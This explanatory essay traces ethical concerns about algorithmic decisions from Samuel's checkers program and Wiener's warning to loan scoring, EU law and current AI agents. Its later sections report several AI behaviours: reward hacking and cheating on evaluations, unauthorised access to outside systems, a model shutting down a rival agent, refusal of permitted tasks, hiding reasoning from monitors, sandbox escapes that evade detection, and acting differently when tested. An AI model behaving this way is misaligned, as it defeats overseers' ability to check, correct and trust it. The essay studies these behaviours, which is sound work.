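# Ethical concerns about autonomous algorithms, from early data processing to today's AI

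## What it means for an algorithm to decide, and what people feared

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. Most algorithms, such as one that sorts a spreadsheet, raise no moral question. Those that do usually turn data about people or events into a score, a ranking or a decision, and so decide something that a person used to decide. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Müller (2020) lists outputs ranging from a restaurant tip to a refusal of bail and an attack on a military target.

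Around 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a learning machine might act too fast for its makers to correct it. By the end of the 1970s, French lawmakers had restricted decisions that computers made alone. Through several generations of hardware, people have kept asking whether a machine should make such decisions, who is responsible for the results, and whether anyone can check them.

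### From a score to a decision

A bank could have an employee write rules by hand for scoring loan applications, adding points for a steady job and subtracting points for each missed payment. Those rules are already an algorithm. With machine learning, a programmer instead gives the computer the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and a fitting procedure adjusts the program's weights until its outputs match those records as closely as possible. The resulting rules come from the bank's past lending and carry over whatever was odd or unfair about it.

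For a new applicant, the program produces a score, which is a predicted likelihood or rank, such as a 78% chance of repaying. The score affects the applicant only when the bank sets a threshold, the cut-off at which a score triggers an action, and refuses everyone below, say, 80%. The bank cannot choose the threshold from data alone, because the choice also depends on how much it minds bad loans compared with turning away people who would have repaid.

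If software then sends the refusal letter, the bank has made an automated decision, meaning that a computer has produced a decision with real effects on someone without a person actively assessing it. If the software instead passes the 78% to a loan officer who may overrule it, the score is formally a recommendation. But the officer has forty files to get through, and if she approves someone against the score and the loan goes bad, she will have to explain herself, while refusing needs no explanation. People also tend to accept a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2021 review by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, links this to the apparent objectivity of computer output. It warns that even clinicians may accept an algorithm's suggestion that looks odd to them.

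The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores, and banks decided on loans. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, explained that under European data protection law an automated decision must be a decision about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. The difficulty was whether a score could count as a decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They ruled that if a bank draws strongly on a score, the score is itself the automated decision.

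The reasoning also makes sense outside European law. Whether a score is only a recommendation depends on how people use it, not on what the vendor's contract calls it. One rough sign is how often reviewers change the result. They may agree with a system because it is usually right, but a bank whose officers never depart from the score can hardly cite them as a safeguard. Meaningful human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the result.

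### What grew with scale

A clerk with a table of points could do all of this on paper, but computers can do it for far more people. A prejudiced loan officer can harm the few hundred people whose applications she handles in a year, while a program can score every adult in a country. Tsamados and colleagues cite software that managed the health data of millions of US patients, among whom white patients got measurably better care than comparable black patients.

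The number of facts about each person also grew, but more facts are not always better evidence. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 facts about its borrowers, none of them related to repayment, using a statistical test that wrongly passes one unrelated fact in twenty. About 50 of the facts will pass by chance, and each will seem to predict repayment. This is one reason Tsamados and colleagues reject the view that enough data will make up for weak evidence.

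Speed matters mostly because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* gives the example of systems that interact directly with one another, so quickly and in such numbers that people struggle to detect a harm or find its cause.

Reusing one system in many places creates further risks. If ten banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten buy the same score and set the same threshold, the chance is 5%, because an applicant refused by one bank is refused by all of them. A system can also fail when it is moved to a new setting. Tsamados and colleagues describe an algorithm that works at a research hospital but, when used at a rural clinic, allocates care as if the clinic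 had the hospital's resources.

### A fraud detector and a million people

Suppose the bank also screens its 1,000,000 applicants for fraud, and 1% of them commit it. That 1% is the base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is in a group. The bank's detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
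| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 58,500 people, and 9,000 of them, about 15%, are guilty. The other 49,500 are honest people, or false positives. The 1,000 fraudsters the system misses are false negatives. This happens without any malfunction because there are ninety-nine honest applicants for every fraudster, so even a small error rate among the honest can produce more flags than the fraudsters do.

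In general, if *b* is the base rate of fraud, *c* the share of fraudsters the system catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are guilty is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If 10% of people commit fraud, two thirds of those the same detector flags are guilty. A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The detector classifies about 95% of the million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them.

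The bank could raise the threshold. If the stricter setting caught 60% of fraudsters and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, the system would flag 15,900 people, 38% of them guilty, and miss 4,000 fraudsters instead of 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the people flagged. Customers might put up with the original 49,500 false alarms if each led only to a short phone call, but they should not have to if the bank froze their accounts. Checking also costs money. Spending ten minutes on each of the original 58,500 files would take 9,750 hours, or roughly six people working full time for a year. If the bank acts on the flags without hiring people to check them, it has left the decision to the threshold.

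### Degrees of autonomy, and two questions

A system's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and acts without a person approving each step. Autonomy in this sense implies neither consciousness nor free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in its 2026 revision, treats it as relative and gradual. Engineers and lawyers often distinguish degrees of autonomy by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

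That scale leaves out the distinction between technical and decisional autonomy. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this distinction when they reviewed, in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, what philosophers have written about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A system may gather an applicant's records, compare them and draft a letter without any help, and still only advise. A formula that adds up points has almost no technical autonomy, but it in effect makes the decision if a bank always follows it.

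The phrase "the ethics of algorithms" is also ambiguous. Müller distinguishes AI systems as objects, which people make and use as tools, from AI systems as subjects, to which ethics might apply. We can ask whether the bank did wrong in relying on the score, or whether the program did wrong in refusing the loan. The second question requires a much richer idea of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what a morally responsible agent needs on the classical view, including knowledge of the world, control over what it does and the ability to act on reasons.

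In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed four levels of ethical agency. The lowest level covers machines whose use merely has ethical effects, such as robot jockeys. Next come machines with safety built into their design, such as autopilots, then machines that include ethical considerations in their calculations, and finally full ethical agents, such as ordinary adult humans. A machine at the lowest level can do great harm without being something anyone could blame. Disputes over loan scores, hiring software and welfare debts are almost all about how people use machines.

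### Six kinds of concern

By 2016 the literature was large enough to need an overview, which Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues provided in *The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate*. The paper starts with what such algorithms do. They turn data into evidence for a conclusion, which then triggers an action. Because they do this partly autonomously, responsibility is harder to assign. Of the six kinds of concern the paper identifies, three are about the evidence, two are about the effects, and the sixth, traceability, is about both.

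Evidence is inconclusive when it supports only a probability and people act as if it were proof, as a bank would if it treated the 58,500 as fraudsters. Machine learning finds correlations, which may have nothing to do with causes and can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. In Simpson's paradox, for example, a new credit score can do worse than the old one for both salaried and self-employed borrowers, yet look better overall because the bank used it mostly on salaried borrowers, who are easier to predict.

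Inscrutable evidence leads to opacity, which means that the people affected, the users or even the makers cannot see why the system gave a certain result. Secrecy can cause this as easily as complexity. Tsamados and colleagues collect objections to publishing everything as a remedy. Some applicants would learn to game the score, most likely those with the best digital skills, and too much technical detail can leave everyone else with no better understanding. They conclude that transparency is worth having for what it makes possible, such as checking a decision, and not as an end in itself.

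Misguided evidence comes from bad inputs. The data may be incomplete, as when a bank has seldom lent in one district and so has few records of people there repaying. Or the data may contain only a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Deleting sensitive facts such as race does little to fix this, because postcodes can carry much of the same information.

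Unfair outcomes are a separate concern because sound evidence can also produce them. Suppose people who grew up poor default on loans more often. A score that counts childhood poverty might predict defaults well, but many would still think childhood poverty a bad reason to refuse a loan. Tsamados and colleagues cite a count of up to 21 definitions of fairness, many of them inconsistent with one another. This conflict became public over group fairness in American courts.

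Transformative effects are changes in how people live and choose, which can build up without any single bad decision. If borrowers learn that the bank counts job changes against them, some will stay in jobs they ought to leave. Privacy is also affected, because a system can infer facts about a woman from data about people who resemble her, and she cannot prevent this by guarding her own data.

Traceability is the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who should answer for it. A bank may blame its vendor, and the vendor may blame the data. Tsamados and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", the wrong of distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. They give the example of ProPublica's finding that Facebook let advertisers target a category of antisemitic users. Facebook replied that algorithms had built the category from users' own entries, and that it had never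 intended such a use. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems fairly to blame.

### Whether the list held up

The 2021 review, by members of the same research group, updated this map. They kept all six categories, added proposed remedies for each, and acknowledged that the original had no explicit place for the use of algorithms to do social good. They judged that the six categories had held up over time. That judgment deserves some caution, because they looked for new literature partly by searching for "traceability", "fairness", "autonomy" and "discrimination". These terms are close to the categories themselves, so the search was unlikely to turn up a seventh. Others have used the map too. The Council of Europe adapted it for its own account of AI, and *Mapping the Public Debate on Ethical Concerns* applied it to British newspaper coverage.

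No review from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the six kinds of concern in the 2016 list one by one. Cheong and colleagues come closest. They searched a philosophy index on 1 October 2026 for papers on the ethics of AI agents, kept 33, and sorted the concerns in them into eight themes without starting from the 2016 list. The themes still overlap considerably with that list. Responsibility, justice, and delegation and control each have a theme, and transparency falls under responsibility. Weak or bad evidence has no theme of its own, perhaps because people ask an agent to do things more often than they ask it for a verdict. Two other themes, the nature of AI minds and relationships between humans and AI, fit the 2016 list badly. Cheong and colleagues do not claim completeness, and 33 papers by professional philosophers are a narrow sample.

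They also give a modern example of the loan officer's problem. When a coding agent adds a feature to a program, it also sets how long the feature keeps users' data. A developer approves the whole change, but nobody may have deliberately chosen how long to keep the data.

Reviews of language models, the programs behind chatbots, show a similar pattern. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* covers 27 papers, and bias and fairness are the most common concern, with seven papers, ahead of safety, transparency and accountability with four each. Some old concerns have changed. According to *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, a language model's opacity begins with training data that outsiders know little about and extends to how companies build the model into products. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) attributes another change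 to users experiencing a program's output as meaningful expression, which alters how they encounter problems of responsibility, privacy and bias. Dut (2026), in *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries*, a study of AI in monitoring medicines for harm, adds concerns about the devaluing of local cultures and a lack of trust.

### When a concern has persisted

Reviews show that people still write about a concern, but not that the harm still happens or that nobody has fixed it. By a stricter test, a concern persists only if it recurs in newer systems and no working remedy has addressed it. A working remedy reduces the harm in actual use, so a statement of principles does not qualify, and neither does a legal right that hardly anyone can exercise. A concern that returns with a different cause, or needs a different remedy, has changed form. Some concerns fade, such as the fear,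 recalled in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that trains were too fast for the soul.

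## A checkers program that learned, and Norbert Wiener's warning

In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he could. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that this took eight to ten hours of machine play. Norbert Wiener, who had made his name with the book *Cybernetics*, took the program as evidence that people can lose control of machines they have built. Samuel thought this was nonsense and said so in the journal that had published Wiener's argument. The program they argued about could only make moves on a checkerboard, but AI agents now run commands on real computers, which makes it possible to test both men's claims.

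### How the program played

No computer of the time could play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel put the number of move choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead instead, usually three, and went further when a capture was pending. It then gave each position it had reached a score of the form

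score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* measures one feature of the board, such as how many more pieces the machine has than its opponent, or how freely those pieces can move. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much its feature counts.

The program assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move leads to a position worth +20 or −10, depending on the reply, and another leads to +5 or +3. The program valued these moves at −10 and +3, so it played the second. It repeated this calculation backwards from the furthest positions it considered to the current one, a procedure called minimax. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

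### How it learned

In the simpler kind of learning, the program memorised positions from its games together with their scores. When a later three-move search ended at a saved position, the stored score already reflected a search three moves beyond it, so the search was effectively six moves deep. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

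Samuel also had to fix a problem with endgames. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so almost every move led to a position that the program scored as won. The scores therefore didn't distinguish the move that finished the game from the others, and the program could keep moving indefinitely without winning. Samuel lowered a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

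The more ambitious method changed the weights. Samuel set up two copies of the player, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. If Alpha scored a position at 4 and then, at its next turn, looked ahead and arrived at a score of 9, the earlier estimate had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had raised it and away from those that had lowered it. The program also tracked how often each feature matched the direction of the error. It moved features that rarely matched to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others, using 16 of the 38 at any time. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost or fallen behind in three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it wouldn't stay stuck with poor weights.

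Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel called the learning surprisingly fast but "quite erratic". He then made several repairs, partly because an opponent's bad play often fooled the program, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. His later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much better program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

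Samuel set the program's goal himself, instead of having the program learn it, by fixing the term for piece advantage with a positive sign. He wrote that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and would have got better at it with practice. A footnote describes a subtler danger. The learning method favoured scores that agreed with later scores, so a feature that never changed would have met that standard perfectly, and the program might have ended up counting the squares on the board. The fixed term for piece advantage prevented this.

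### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who believe this conclude that humans can always correct a machine. The checkers machine was his counterexample. It used a fixed list of features, yet its tactics and the weights it settled on surprised those who played it. He thought that a machine that learns to beat its own programmer has escaped "completely effective control".

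Wiener thought people could perhaps work out any machine's behaviour eventually, but they might finish long after the machine had done its work. An off switch does not help an operator who learns too late that he needs it, just as good brakes do not help a driver who notices a wall too late. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

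Wiener then turned to the purpose people give a machine. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets exactly that, as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected similar results whenever people give a task to something foreign to them, describe its purpose incompletely and cannot interrupt it. He wrote that they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

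Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons, an early forerunner of today's autonomous weapons. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

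In the last part, Wiener argued that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less clever Roman masters. As machines operated at higher levels, he believed, the machine takeover that the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler had imagined would come nearer.

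### Samuel's reply

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what someone put into it. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He held that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

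This argument is stronger than it may sound to a reader who has used a modern chatbot. When a calculator multiplies two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new to everyone, but it would be silly to say that the calculator had escaped control. Being surprised by a result means only that we didn't foresee it. Samuel could inspect the weights that made up his checkers player and return them to an earlier state by hand. When the program behaved badly, he worked out why and changed the rules. He knew the machine far better than Wiener did, and nothing in his account suggests that it had goals that competed with his.

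In notes on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) also accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". If people talk as though a machine wanted something, they may stop asking who chose its goal and who profited. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

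### What they disagreed about

Much of the disagreement depends on what "put in" means. Every weight in Alpha followed from Samuel's rules and the games it had played, so in that sense he had put everything in. But he had not foreseen the weights, and he acknowledged at the start of his paper that he had not known their correct signs or sizes. Wiener's argument depends only on this lack of foresight. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do, so pointing out that a human gave it its purpose does not answer Wiener.

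Samuel and Wiener do differ over how reassuring it is to know where a machine's purpose came from. Samuel expected people to notice bad behaviour and correct the instructions, as he had done between one series of games and the next. Wiener was thinking of cases where the harm comes before the correction. Checkers could not settle this, since a bad game wasted only computer time.

Samuel's reply is strongest against the analogy with slavery. The Greek philosopher had his own purposes before any Roman bought him, and Wiener never explains how a machine would acquire any. Wiener could have answered that a capable helper needs discretion, because nobody can spell out every step of a hard task, and that discretion leaves room to depart from what the master wants. This claim is weaker than Butler's idea of a takeover but easier to believe. Samuel's choice between magic and mechanism is also less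 awkward than he supposes, since many philosophers accept that human beings are physical mechanisms and still think they have wills.

Wiener had once agreed with Samuel. In a paper that Samuel dated to 1952, Wiener wrote that the machine's dangers were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted the line in 1981 and said the conclusion was still valid.

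### Goals as stated and goals as meant

An AI agent today is usually a language model running in a loop. It receives a task, takes an action such as running a command, receives the result and takes another action. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores many attempts at a task and a procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score has the same role as piece advantage in Samuel's program, in that people choose it and training adjusts everything else to fit it. When a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the point of the task, researchers call this reward hacking.

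They have now documented it many times. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had an AI review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since looked for the same behaviour in its security tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network without breaking certain rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. One task was impossible because of a setup error, and the model working on it tried to reach AISI's own systems from the open internet. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

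AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and Samuel could accept all of these findings. The testers wanted to measure a skill but specified a string of characters as the goal, and the models acted to obtain that string. Wiener's fairy tales describe the same mistake, and ranking posts in a news feed by their number of reactions can lead to it too.

Other results give more support to Samuel's view. AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and concluded that the way a company trains its models matters a good deal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates of reward hacking from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a developer can get the rate as low as 0.8% on a test, reward hacking is probably not an unavoidable result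 of giving a machine a goal.

A clearer statement of the purpose also helps, as Wiener would have predicted. AISI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into simulated security tasks to see whether it would attack targets outside the task. It carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. When the testers added that anything they had not listed was off limits, the behaviour fell substantially, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. But incomplete instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's written reasoning often included the limit that its actions then crossed. Unlike the bottle factory, where nothing represents the owner's wish to sell the bottles, Astra often had the relevant information but did not act on it.

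Some researchers doubt that the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is the main danger. In 2026 a group from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented a paper comparing models' answers over many attempts at the same problem. A model with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, but they found that failures became more scattered on harder tasks. They predicted that AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on accidents, because the method needs tasks with a known right answer and many of the settings where AI could do serious harm do not have one. The objection is fair, but the finding still counts against the view that every failure comes from a machine faithfully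 pursuing the wrong goal.

A recent corporate argument resembles Samuel's. In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this claim. The configuration error was human, and it explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether they should have realised this and stopped.

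### Speed

Suppose a company sets 10,000 AI agents to work on an open problem in mathematics, and they find a proof after 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work. A person who reviewed all of it at the speed it was done, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 440 years.

Nobody would need to do that if a computer could check the finished proof line by line, and an unchecked proof would harm no one in the meantime. Speed prevents oversight only when people cannot check the product before it takes effect. A person still has to read the theorem, because the software confirms that the argument proves the statement as written but cannot check whether that statement is what the mathematicians meant.

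Most work that agents do has no such checker and can take effect at once. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found the other three and missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at a minute each. The search found nothing else as serious, but that result depends on Claude's judgment of what Claude had done. In July, an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the incident caught officials unawares, and that OpenAI then said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

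According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day. In November 2026 AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister, warning that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that AI had helped the company make about two years' progress in one year, but that human researchers were still in control.

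### Reading the machine's reasoning

Wiener thought that automation would keep designers from effectively understanding the stages by which a machine reached its conclusions. For a few years, language models seemed to offer a way around this problem. They do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and a person or another model can read these steps while the agent works. Much of an agent's monitorability comes from this text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

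The models' written reasoning was never a complete record. In its study of cheating, AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways oversight could get worse. By December, the institute had measurements, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

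*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to check in such cases. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

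In another experiment, AISI instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the tests, whose maker AISI did not name. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The company's safeguards were off during the tests. Monitoring still works, though less well than it did, and it caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

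OpenAI's tests support this. According to Financial Express, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning ran to about a thousand tokens, against 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models. Tokens are the word-fragments that models read and write. According to an OpenAI study covered by Inc. Russia, being able to change the text does not prove an intention to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The study also found that training methods, design choices and the wish to save computing power all affect how much reasoning is visible. People have to choose between a stronger model with a short chain of written reasoning and a smaller one with a long chain, as Samuel would have recognised. The smaller model can sometimes match the stronger one and is easier to monitor, but it costs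 more to run.

### Intelligence and obedience

The evidence does not show that the most capable models are the least obedient, which we would expect if Wiener was right about servants. AISI found no such pattern in cheating, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results. Financial Express reported that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

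However, good behaviour on tests has become harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, perhaps more often than researchers can detect. A model that scores well may be obedient, or it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Wiener imagined that machines would become less subservient as they became more intelligent, but so far their intelligence has done more to weaken our ability to check for subservience than to reduce it.

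His weaker point about discretion has held up better. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent when several agents were competing for resources in a shared workspace. It also refused some permitted tasks on ethical grounds or tried to negotiate their limits. The Japanese technology site @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports the company's worry that a model becomes harder to predict the more it relies on this kind of judgment. Many people would want a model to refuse a harmful order, but that refusal depends on the same capacity that makes the model less than completely subservient.

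### Why the present risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that depart from what people intended. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, as @IT noted. One limitation it lists is that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

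METR examined this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They also questioned the report's methodology, as thezvi noted. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

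Wiener took similar comfort in 1960, when he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, even as that level moved "upwards and upwards". The level has since risen a long way. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents recreating complex programs without seeing the original code, in some cases a job that would take people weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research beyond what safety measures can handle. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

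## Laws against decisions made by computer alone

While Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that might escape control, governments were moving their records onto computers. In the 1960s the public debate was mostly about those records, and people feared a single file that would hold everything about them. French legislators later also asked whether a computer should decide anything based on such a file. The rule they wrote in 1978 survives in European law, and in August 2026 a regulator used it to fine Uber €824,990,000.

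### The fear of the central file

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale asked the US government to bring its statistics together in a National Data Center. Federal agencies held about 600 large bodies of data on some 100 million punched cards and 30,000 reels of tape, and the committee wanted to make them easier for researchers to find and combine. But when a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held hearings in 1966, its members worried mainly that the government would keep a dossier on every citizen. Paul Baran, an engineer who had worked out how to build large computer networks, told them that a central building hardly mattered, because agencies could get the same result by linking their separate computers.

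Congress never funded the national data center, but Baran was right that stopping it would not stop others from linking records. Credit agencies today draw on the records of many companies, so they do not need a national center.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed five principles. No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. People should be able to find out what their record contains and how an organisation uses it, stop the organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent, and correct mistakes. Whoever keeps the records should make sure they are reliable enough for their purpose and guard against misuse. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies.

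These principles govern records but barely restrict how decisions are made. A bank could keep accurate files, show them to anyone who asked, use them only for lending, and still let a computer refuse a loan.

The French argument also began with a file. In March 1974, *Le Monde* revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identifying number to connect everything the state held on each citizen. The newspaper's headline described it as a hunt for the French. The scandal led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of January 1978.

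### What the French legislators wrote

The French government's 1976 draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public offices. Parliament extended the restriction to private companies, according to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), a legal history of the rule. Article 2 of the final law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. It barred public offices and private bodies from basing such a judgment on that processing alone. A judge therefore could not use a computer profile even as advice, while a bank could use one if the decision also rested on something else.

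Article 3 gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone used the results against them. Lawyers were still arguing about that right almost fifty years later.

The legislators gave their reasons in a 1977 Senate report. They had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States, scores meant to measure a person's criminal tendency, and did not want them in France. (American courts later adopted similar tools, the best known of which is COMPAS.) The legislators also feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they admitted that human decisions are fallible. They expected a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where someone has to interpret the law. Djeffal points out that these were worries about the future, since the report was not about any particular French system.

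The worry about responsibility is the strongest of these because it applies even when the computer is right. An official who refuses a benefit has to be able to defend the refusal, but if she can say that the computer made the decision, she no longer has to.

### Weizenbaum's argument

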